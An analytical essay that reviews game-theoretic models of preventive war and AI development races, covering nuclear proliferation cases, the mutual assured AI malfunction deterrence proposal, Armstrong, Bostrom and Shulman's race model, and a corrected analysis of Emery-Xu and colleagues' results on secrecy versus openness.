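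In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe also test their argument on real nuclear programmes. They report that the programmes' progress and intelligence estimates of it explain the character and outcome of most of the confrontations over them. They count a programme as nearing success when the low end of the American estimate of the time left is four years or less. Iran fits the argument reasonably well. By their account, from 2003 to early 2005 the United States and Israel thought Iran was within four years of a bomb, and then the Americans moved their estimate back to at least 2010. Bas and Coe assume that one or both countries seriously considered an attack in 2003 and 2005, though the records are still secret.

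Actual bombings of nuclear programmes fit the model less well. Israel struck an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian one in the 1980s. Bas and Coe themselves code all three programmes as early-stage, and no attacker as believing that a bomb was close. Their model includes only full-scale war, so it does little to explain limited strikes, which a state may prefer to make early. The evidence supports the claim that estimates of progress matter, but not the stronger claim that states wait to attack until a bomb is near.

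### Attacking without evidence

Debs and Monteiro model a state that, unlike the one in Bas and Coe's model, may not know whether its rival is trying to arm. The rival first decides whether to pay for a military programme that will make it stronger later. The state then gets a signal, which can miss an existing programme, and either attacks or offers a deal. Because the rival is tempted to start a programme that might go undetected, the state may attack without any evidence of one.

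In a made-up example, a state gets a payoff of 0.20 if it stays unarmed and is left alone, 0.50 if it arms successfully, and 0.05 if its opponent attacks. Arming lowers its payoff by 0.05. The opponent gets 0.80 from peace with an unarmed rival, 0.50 from peace with an armed one, and 0.65 from attacking either.

- If the opponent detects arming more than 56 per cent of the time, the state does not arm and there is no war.
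- If it detects arming only 30 per cent of the time, neither side can settle on a fixed plan. The state arms with probability 0.59. An opponent that has seen nothing still attacks 70 per cent of the time, and half of those attacks hit a state that did not arm.

These errors become more common when attacking is more attractive. If an attack were worth 0.70 to the opponent, the state would arm less often, with probability 0.42, but two thirds of the attacks made without evidence would hit an unarmed state. Debs and Monteiro draw the same conclusion about preventive wars that work well. The threat of attack deters more states from arming, so a larger share of the states attacked are unarmed.

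### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought Iraq could make a bomb within a year if it obtained nuclear material abroad, but otherwise probably not until 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. International inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and in early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, said they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons.

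An earlier intelligence failure helped cause the false alarm that led to the 2003 Iraq War. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American agencies had believed. In 2002 analysts remembered that error and tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

Debs and Monteiro use Iraq to illustrate their argument, and it suits their model better than Bas and Coe's. In Bas and Coe's model, a mistaken war is an attack on a real programme that has made little progress, but Iraq had no nuclear programme. The United States also estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to build its own bomb, which is longer than the four years that Bas and Coe count as nearing success. And in their model the inspectors' findings should have reassured the United States, at least for a while. *A Model of Arms Proliferation and Prevention*,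 an earlier draft of their article, describes this happening in the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors showed that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary. In 2003 the inspectors' findings changed little, either because American leaders distrusted them or because those leaders had other reasons for war that inspections could not remove. Historians still disagree about which explanation is right, so Iraq is weaker evidence for any model of uncertainty than it first appears.

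Saddam had reasons not to clear up the doubt, as states often do when they bargain. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons. He also found it hard to prove that he had none, because Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could not account for them to inspectors later. Iraq had also lied to inspectors for years, so its denials were hard to believe even when they were true. Saddam seems to have doubted until very late that the Americans would march on Baghdad, which made the ambiguity look less dangerous to him than it was.

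### What mutual assured AI malfunction requires states to see

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes the mechanism as mutual vulnerability, in which each state could attack the infrastructure the other's AI depends on. For the threat to deter only the bids it targets, states must be able to recognise a dangerous project, notice it in time, and tell when a rival has stopped.

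The most important threshold in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, argues that this is a poor red line because it may be hard to see and leave too little time to respond. He wants red lines that states would cross earlier and more visibly. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but automation of research can increase gradually, and two governments may disagree about when it has gone too far.

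An earlier line gives more warning but also produces more false alarms. A large data centre, for example, may be running only ordinary commercial services. If 30 per cent of harmless programmes cross the line instead of 10 per cent, then in the first example only 40 per cent of crossings indicate real danger, down from 67 per cent. Deciding whether to sabotage a rival on that evidence is much harder than Abecassis's preference for early lines suggests.

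Bas and Coe's model also shows why a clear signal may not be enough. Even if the watching state always learns the rival's stage at the start of each period, the rival still finishes first with probability $\lambda$, because it may complete both stages between two observations. The draft of their article puts the delay between a discovery and an attack at a few months to a year. If AI research accelerates so much that the rival has an even chance of completing the late stage within that time, it finishes first half the time, even against an opponent with perfect intelligence. The three proponents of MAIM expect a recursion to move quickly, so timely warning would have to come from the preparations for it.

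Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could easily miss these preparations. Chips and data centres are the easiest signs to track, but a more efficient training method can make them misleading. He expects false alarms as well as missed breakthroughs. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing roughly that states do not need a perfect view. A project large enough to matter needs many people and machines, and foreign intelligence services can reach some of them.

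History partly supports that reply. Hatz cites a study by the philosopher Toby Ord of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects the key ideas of an AI project to leak at a similar rate, even under comparable security. But the United States knew much less about the Soviet programme. American analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A follower that spies well on an open leader might therefore have the warning that MAIM requires, while a leader facing a more secretive follower might not.

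In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect rivals to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computer networks. These points concern war in general, but they apply equally to sabotage, because a government that cannot measure a lead also cannot be sure that a rival is bidding for dominance.

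States must also be able to show that they have stopped. Otherwise a state gains nothing by giving in to the threat, since its rival may attack anyway, as the United States did in Iraq. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to be more open with each other, and suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report whether it complies without revealing its secrets. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements. A state that suspects its rival of cheating would need to trust these inspectors, and they could only inspect the sites they knew about.

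In December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear programme, and within weeks American aircraft were carrying its enrichment equipment to Tennessee. This was convincing because Libya could not easily start again without the equipment. But a state that gave up an AI system could keep a copy of it, and its researchers would still know how they had built it. Removing the state's chips would come closer to what Libya did, but would be convincing only if the rival knew how many chips there were.

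## How knowledge of capabilities changes the safety of a race

Better information mostly helps the states in the examples so far, because it leads to acceptable offers and fewer mistaken attacks. But if two states race anyway, each also has to decide how careful to be, and more knowledge of capabilities can then make a disaster more likely.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this with a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A journal published a version in 2016. The competitors in the model are teams of AI developers. Extending it to states means treating each state as one team, which makes most sense if the government directs the country's AI programme or one company dominates it.

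### The model

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, which measures how fast it could build AI if it took no precautions, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, so only the winner's safety matters.

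The payoffs are the same as in the earlier formula, with enmity now written $e$ instead of $\eta$. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Each team's capability is an independent random number between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If $\mu$ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 on average, and dropping precautions rarely changes who wins. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a team that drops all precautions beats any team that keeps them all.

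The teams choose their safety levels at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for an equilibrium under three information structures, the same three that Emery-Xu and colleagues later compared.

### Safety when nobody knows anything

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team is then in the same position and chooses the same $s$, so each wins with probability $1/n$.

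If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it also beats a best rival whose capability is up to $\varepsilon$ higher than its own. This adds $\varepsilon/\mu$ to its chance of winning. Winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it, because it gets $s$ instead of $(1-e)s$. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its payoff by $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so $es/\mu = 1/n$, which gives

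$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu \ge en$, every team takes full precautions and there is no risk.

### Safety when each team knows its own capability

A team that knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals' can choose its safety level $s(x)$ based on $x$. In equilibrium the most capable team wins, so this team wins with probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. Its expected loss from lowering its safety by $\varepsilon$ is therefore $\varepsilon(x/\mu)^{n-1}$.

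The gain is a little harder to work out. A slightly stronger rival spends some of its extra capability on safety, so its score rises by only $1 - s'(x)$ for each extra unit of capability. By cutting its safety by $\varepsilon$, a team therefore overtakes rivals that are up to $\varepsilon/(1 - s'(x))$ stronger. Its chance of winning rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{(n-1)\,x^{n-2}}{(1-s'(x))\,\mu^{n-1}}.$$

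Multiplying this by $e\,s(x)$ and setting it equal to the cost leaves $e(n-1)\,s(x) = x\,(1 - s'(x))$. The solution is

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{a}, \qquad a = e(n-1) + 1,$$

up to a maximum of 1. For two teams, $a$ is simply $1 + e$. The range $\mu$ has dropped out. A team that knows its own capability takes the same precautions however strong its rivals might be.

To get the overall risk, one averages $1 - s(x)$ over the possible capabilities of the winner, which have density $n x^{n-1}/\mu^n$:

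$$P(\text{disaster}) = \int_0^\mu (1 - s(x))\,\frac{n x^{n-1}}{\mu^n}\,dx = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)\,a} & \mu < a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a^n}{(n+1)\,\mu^n} & \mu \ge a. \end{cases}$$

### Safety when everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the gap $\Delta$ between the two strongest teams matters. Suppose the strongest team sets its safety at $s$. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its own safety just below $s - \Delta$, which would give it a payoff of about $s - \Delta$. Losing gives it $(1 - e)s$. It prefers to lose as long as $(1-e)s \ge s - \Delta$, or $s \le \Delta/e$. The strongest team therefore chooses

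$$s_{\text{top}} = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

or full precautions if the gap is at least $e$. The gap has density $n(\mu - \Delta)^{n-1}/\mu^n$, and averaging over it gives

$$P(\text{disaster}) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \mu < e, \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\,\mu^n} & \mu \ge e. \end{cases}$$

### Three cases with two teams

The chance of disaster for two teams in three different settings is as follows.

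| Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's set $s = 2/(1 \times 2) = 1$ and take no risk. If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it sets $s = x/2$. The larger of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1. The gap exceeds 1 in only a quarter of races, and the winner's safety averages 0.58.

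Halving $\mu$ to 1 makes cutting corners more valuable, which raises the risk in all three columns. Private and public information now give exactly the same result, because half the winner's average capability of 2/3 equals the average gap of 1/3.

Public information is safer than private when enmity $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, because safety responds more to enmity under public information. When capabilities are public, a follower that does not much mind losing has little reason to overtake. The strongest team knows this, so halving enmity doubles that team's safety for any given capability gap. When capabilities are private, safety is $x/(1+e)$ for two teams, so halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises it by only a third.

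Under the formulas, if $\mu$ is below $e$, public information is safer than private for any enmity below 1 and any number of teams. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until $\mu$ reaches about 1.67. Above that, private information is safer, and the difference can be large. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 10$, the risk is 1.3 per cent under private information and 9.7 per cent under public information.

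The 67 per cent in the bottom row depends on a choice between equilibria. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. The stronger team then sets its safety at 0.2 and the follower sets its own at 0.1. But the follower expects to lose, so its safety level doesn't affect its payoff and it might as well drop all precautions. The stronger team would then have to cut its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, and neither could do better by changing only its own plan. If followers always behaved like this, the risk in that row would be 83 per cent, which is worse than under private information. Game theorists usually discard such an equilibrium because the follower would rather lose than win without precautions. A government trying to look reckless might still threaten to race without them.

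### Weak winners and close rivals

Different races are dangerous under private and public information. Take $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$ again, with three possible pairs of capabilities.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 80% | 70% |

A team with capability 1.8 that knows nothing about its rival thinks it is probably ahead. It is careful, because cutting safety would mostly add risk to a race it would probably win anyway. A team at 0.4 expects to lose, so it has little to protect and takes large risks to improve its chances. Those risks cause harm only if it wins, which happens only when its rival is even weaker.

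When capabilities are public, how safely the winner acts depends on its lead over its closest rival, not on its own capability. A team with capability 1.8 must drop most of its precautions to stop a rival at 1.6 from overtaking it. If the two were equally capable, neither would take any precautions in equilibrium, and disaster would be certain.

Private information becomes much safer as $\mu$ rises because a disaster under private information requires every team to be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu^n$. Under public information, a disaster only requires the top two teams to be close, and the probability of that falls in proportion to $1/\mu$.

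For two states, the second table matters more than the average risk. A leader and a follower that everyone knows to be nearly level are in the worst position, while a leader with a wide and well-known lead can take full precautions. The model leaves out attacks, but a wide lead might also tempt the follower to attack before the leader's breakthrough, so the gap that makes the race safe could make war more likely.

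### More competitors

With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five changes the risk as follows.

| | $\mu = 1$, two teams | $\mu = 1$, five teams | $\mu = 5$, two teams | $\mu = 5$, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anything | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Each knows its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| All public | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When capabilities are public, adding teams narrows the gap between the best two, so the risk always rises. When capabilities are private, adding teams makes each one more reckless but also makes a weak winner less likely. At $\mu = 5$ the second effect is stronger, so five teams are safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues still see little use in splitting teams up, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other. They recommend encouraging groups to merge.

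The number of teams matters even in a race between two states, because each state may contain several companies that also race each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases the share spent on speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if someone reaches AGI.

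They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This cannot happen in the 2013 model, where disaster has a payoff of 0, the lowest possible. The same reasoning could apply to a state that thinks the technology is not worth the risk but expects its rival to build it anyway.

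More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical size they can also make it safer, because firms can spend on both speed and safety. If a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too.

These results from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support the part of the 2013 model about crowding, at least for firms sharing a fixed pool of resources. They neither support nor undermine its result about information, because none of them depends on varying what firms know about each other.

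### An information hazard

Bostrom had earlier used the term information hazard for the harm that can come from spreading true information. In this model, the harm comes from teams responding sensibly to what they know, whereas the usual worry is that someone will misuse a fact, such as a recipe for a poison. On average, all the teams would be better off if none of them knew anything about capabilities.

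But no team would choose to stay ignorant. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, two ignorant teams take full precautions and each expects a payoff of 0.50. If one of them secretly learns its own capability $x$, its best response is to set its safety at $(1+x)/2$ when $x$ is below 1 and to keep full precautions otherwise. This raises its expected payoff to 0.52 and lowers its rival's to 0.44. If both learn their own capabilities and adjust to each other, each expects only 0.33. So even if two states agreed to stay ignorant, each would have a reason to cheat.

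Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that this case was realistic because research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it, so they were in effect ignorant of their own capability. This is only partly convincing. Uncertainty about how hard AI is affects every team, and adding the same unknown number to each team's capability does not change who wins. A state with far more chips and researchers than its rival can be fairly sure it is ahead without knowing how far away the goal is. Uncertainty about which route will work fits the argument better, because one team may have bet on the right route and another on the wrong one.

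Ignorance is therefore not much of a policy option. A government can influence whether states know each other's capabilities, so its choice is between private and public information.

### Secrecy against trust

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping private knowledge secret when either is higher. This seems to favour secrecy between two hostile states. However, they add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so to reach an agreement.

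The formulas give a rough idea of how much that footnote matters. With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, secrecy lowers the risk from a race from 42 to 33 per cent. Suppose an agreement would remove the risk, but the states cannot reach one if they keep their capabilities secret. Openness is then safer if it gives them more than a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, because 80 per cent of 42 is about 33. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, secrecy lowers the risk from 10 to 3 per cent, and openness is safer only if the chance of agreement is above 69 per cent.

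So the case for openness is strongest when cutting corners is an effective way to win, since the race is then dangerous whatever the two sides know. It is weakest when the more capable side will nearly always win. However, a state does not know $\mu$, and two states might disagree about it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, each state's capability is fixed before the race begins, and revealing it does not change it. Real disclosures often change capabilities, since a leader may have to give away a training method to prove its strength. The model also treats states' capabilities as independent draws, but states that copy each other's methods will tend to have similar capabilities. Close races would then be more common, making public information more dangerous than the formulas imply.

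Sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, with their safety effort held fixed. In an illustrative scenario with three labs, racing takes them through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to that pace without a rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all of the danger that its own research added.

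This is compatible with the result that close rivals are reckless, because openness means different things in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams know that they are level but can still get ahead by cutting corners, whereas in Gan's model no lab can get ahead because the others immediately have whatever it discovers. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave out some research, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Two rival states would have to accept sharing findings with each other as the purpose of the arrangement.

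In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a team that is just behind can win for certain by cutting its safety slightly. This is why close races are so dangerous under public information. *Information Hazards in AI Races* instead assumes that better performance raises the probability of winning, so luck also affects who wins.

The teams also choose their safety levels once and at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues imagine them reaching the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. But a team that can see its rivals' cuts could also see their restraint and match it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that observing rivals and coordinating with them over time do not arise in a static race.

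The teams in the model cannot bargain. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to move away from the equilibrium but do not model them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds one such agreement for firms, in which the winner gives a promised share of its prize to good causes. A firm that cares about those causes then loses less when a rival wins, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety.

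For example, suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and both know that the leading one is ahead by 0.2. Without a pledge, the leading firm sets its safety at 0.4, so it expects 0.40 and its rival 0.20. Now suppose both firms value donated money at 70 per cent of what it would be worth to the winner to keep it. If the winner pledges 68 per cent of the prize, the loser gets about four fifths as much as the winner, which is enough for the leading firm to take full precautions. The two firms then expect 0.80 and 0.64. The pledge doubles the leading firm's expected payoff because it replaces a 40 per cent chance of 1 with a certain 0.80.

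Knowing each other's capabilities often makes this agreement easier to reach. Bova and colleagues compare pledges that firms make before they know any capabilities with pledges they make once all capabilities are public. When capabilities are public and the race is not already fully safe, firms can always find an acceptable pledge if they regard a donation as at most half as bad as disaster. When firms pledge before capabilities are known, that limit is about 40 per cent in a typical two-firm race. In very dangerous races, with high enmity or many firms, agreeing before capabilities are known can be easier. In their model, public information can therefore make a race more dangerous but also easier to avoid.

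Bova and colleagues leave out pledges made while each firm knows only its own capability, because a pledge would then also signal hidden strength. Two rival states are most likely to be in that position when they start to negotiate, and a leader may then gamble on a low offer. The states would also need a reason to believe that the winner would pay what it pledged. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it, and a state that had won the race would have even less to fear from a court.

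## When the stronger programme may still lose

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, so that a state that is behind may still win the race. They revisit whether it is dangerous for two states to know each other's capabilities, and conclude that openness is riskier than secrecy only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Their reasoning is useful, but one of their formulas seems wrong, and correcting it changes the answer in their main example.

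### How luck changes the race

Most of the model stays the same. A state with capability $x$ and safety level $s$ has a performance of $k = x - s$, and enmity is $\eta$ again, because $e$ now stands for the exponential constant. What is new is the chance that state $i$ beats state $j$:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(k_i - k_j)}}.$$

The parameter $m$, decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time if $m$ is 5, 73 per cent if it is 10 and 99 per cent if it is 50. If $m$ is zero, each state wins half the time, whatever the lead. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent and the model becomes the one from 2013.

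One unit of performance is what a state gains by dropping all its precautions. Suppose that would save it a year. At $m = 6$, a state with a one-month lead then wins 62 per cent of the time, rising to 82 per cent with a three-month lead and 95 per cent with a six-month lead, so the race is still fairly predictable.

Luck makes cutting corners on safety less attractive, because doing so is sure to increase the danger but only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. The size of this effect depends on what the states know.

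If neither state knows any capabilities, both choose the same safety level,

$$s = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\mu}{2\eta\,[F(\mu) - F(0)]}\right\},$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a state's capability after adding luck to it. Without luck, $F(\mu) - F(0)$ equals 1, which gives the earlier formula. Luck spreads the distribution beyond the range from 0 to $\mu$, so the difference shrinks and safety rises. With $\mu = 1.44$ and $\eta = 0.9$, safety is 0.80 without luck and 0.95 at $m = 6$.

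If both capabilities are public, a state that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon m P_i(1 - P_i)$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s_i - (1-\eta)s_j$ to it. The cost is a higher risk of disaster when it wins, which lowers its payoff by $\varepsilon P_i$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

$$s_i - (1-\eta)s_j = \frac{1}{m(1 - P_i)}.$$

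This has no simple solution in general, but it has one when the two states are level. Each then wins half the time, and both choose $s = 2/(\eta m)$, up to a maximum of 1.

Without luck, two states that know they are level take no precautions. When luck matters and $\eta = 0.9$, they set their safety at 0.37 if $m = 6$ and take full precautions if $m$ is 2.2 or less. In the example where dropping precautions saves a year, $m = 2.2$ means a six-month lead wins only 75 per cent of the time. Anyone who thinks a six-month lead in AI is worth no more than that has much less reason to worry about a close race than the 2013 model suggests.

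When the gap is wide, luck instead raises the risk of disaster. Suppose one state leads by 1. Without luck, it takes full precautions and is certain to win. At $m = 6$ it still takes full precautions, but the follower sets its safety at 0.30 and wins 15 per cent of the time, so the risk of disaster is about 10 per cent.

Disclosing capabilities makes the race fairly safe when states learn that they are far apart, but leads them to cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close.

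### Whether secrecy or openness is safer

For private information, where each state knows only its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the equilibrium as

$$s(x) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\int_{-\infty}^{x} F(c)^{\eta}\,dc}{F(x)^{\eta}}\right\}.$$

More capable states are more careful, as in the earlier model. Without luck, the formula reduces to $x/(1+\eta)$.

Their main result compares private and public information at $\mu = 1.44$ and $\eta = 0.9$. Public information is safer when $m$ is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. They explain the switch by how quickly states respond to luck. Under public information, evenly matched states cut corners because a small reduction in safety brings a large gain, so their safety rises quickly as $m$ falls. Under private information, a state doesn't know whether its rival is close, so its safety changes more slowly.

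In the model without luck, these values of $\mu$ and $\eta$ give a risk of about 49 per cent under both private and public information, so any difference between the two risks at a finite $m$ must come from luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also state when public information is riskier as $m$ grows without limit. Their published condition is that $\mu$ must exceed $((1+\eta)^3 + \eta^2)/(3\eta)$, and Emery-Xu and colleagues printed the same condition in their working paper of August 2023. The cube should be a square. If $\mu$ is at least $1 + \eta$, the formulas without luck simplify to a risk of $\eta/\mu - \eta^2/(3\mu^2)$ under public information and $(1+\eta)^2/(3\mu^2)$ under private information. The public risk is higher when

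$$\mu > \frac{(1+\eta)^2 + \eta^2}{3\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ this gives 1.67, as in the earlier comparison, while the cube gives 2.42. When enmity is above about 0.62, public information is riskier at every $\mu$ of at least $1 + \eta$, so the break-even point is below $1 + \eta$. At $\eta = 0.9$ the break-even point is almost exactly 1.44. With the cube it would be 2.84, and public information would be safer at $\mu = 1.44$ even without luck, which contradicts the paper's limits.

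The cube looks like a misprint. More seriously, the formula for private information doesn't seem to solve the model when there is luck. It treats luck as a change in the rival's capability, as if the rival then adjusted its safety to match, but in the model luck comes after both states have chosen. At $m = 6$, the formula gives the most capable state a safety level of 0.84. If its rival follows the formula, that state can raise its expected payoff from about 0.71 to 0.72 by choosing 0.92 instead. Less capable states would also gain by choosing more safety, so the formula isn't an equilibrium.

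Each state gains little, but the overall risk changes a lot once they all adjust. A rough numerical solution of the model gives the following chances of disaster.

| Decisiveness $m$ | No information | Public | Private, published formula | Private, numerical solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 18% | 28% | 13% |
| 6 | 5% | 44% | 43% | 35% |
| 10 | 11% | 52% | 47% | 43% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

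With the published formula, the public and private risks cross just below $m = 6$, which matches the reported result. With the numerical solution, private information is safer at all three finite values of $m$. The comparison uses only one pair of values for $\mu$ and $\eta$, so it doesn't show that secrecy is always safer, and public information is sometimes safer even without luck. But the claim that openness is safer in less decisive races needs checking before anyone bases a policy on it.

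The finding that luck usually makes a race safer does not depend on the faulty formula. As $m$ falls from 10 to 3, the risk drops by at least 30 percentage points under both public and private information. Under public information, though, the risk at $m = 10$, the top of the range, is slightly higher than without luck.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The model so far ignores the loser's safety, which makes sense if only the winner ever uses the dangerous technology. But the loser may have tested its own versions along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average,

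$$\hat{s} = \gamma s_{\text{winner}} + (1 - \gamma)s_{\text{loser}},$$

with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.5, both states' precautions matter equally.

This makes states less careful. A state falls behind by taking precautions, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival when the rival wins. If neither state knows any capabilities, safety is multiplied by $\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)$, which is 0.55 when $\eta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. At $m = 6$ and $\mu = 1.44$, safety then falls from 0.95 to 0.52, and the risk rises from 5 to 48 per cent.

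When information is private and enmity is below 1, the least capable states have a reason to be careful, because they expect to lose and their own recklessness could spoil the rival's success. States of middling capability become the most reckless, and they win more often than the weakest do. When information is public, simulations at $m = 5$ and $m = 10$ also show more risk as the loser's share grows.

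How much this matters for AI depends on how dangerous the follower's systems are by the time the leader succeeds. If the two are a few months apart, the follower has probably been training and testing systems almost as capable as the leader's, and $\gamma$ is closer to 0.5 than to 1.

### The atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on nuclear fission, and Emery-Xu and colleagues infer from this that nobody yet felt much pressure to sacrifice safety. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. It then spent heavily on the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of national income in 1944.

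In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but some physicists were still worried when the United States exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945.

This fits the model in outline, since the United States spent more and accepted more danger as success became more certain. But uncertainty about the critical mass was uncertainty about how hard the bomb would be for any country to build. It doesn't show that a country with more physicists and factories was likely to lose to one with fewer, which is what low decisiveness means. Publishing also counts in the model as a change to the information structure, not as a precaution against disaster.

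Fear of losing to Germany helps explain why the Manhattan Project started, but it can't explain why the United States went ahead with the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier, in May 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

The model matches the history of the Manhattan Project best on the effect of learning that a rival is far behind. The German programme never came close to a bomb. The model implies that American leaders would have been more careful if they had known this in 1942, and Einstein's later remark suggests that he, at least, would not have supported the project.

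### Sputnik, South Africa and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Emery-Xu and colleagues test their claims about information with four cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public capabilities. They treat the missile gap as the case with a large gap and private information, in which Soviet bluffing led the United States to race.

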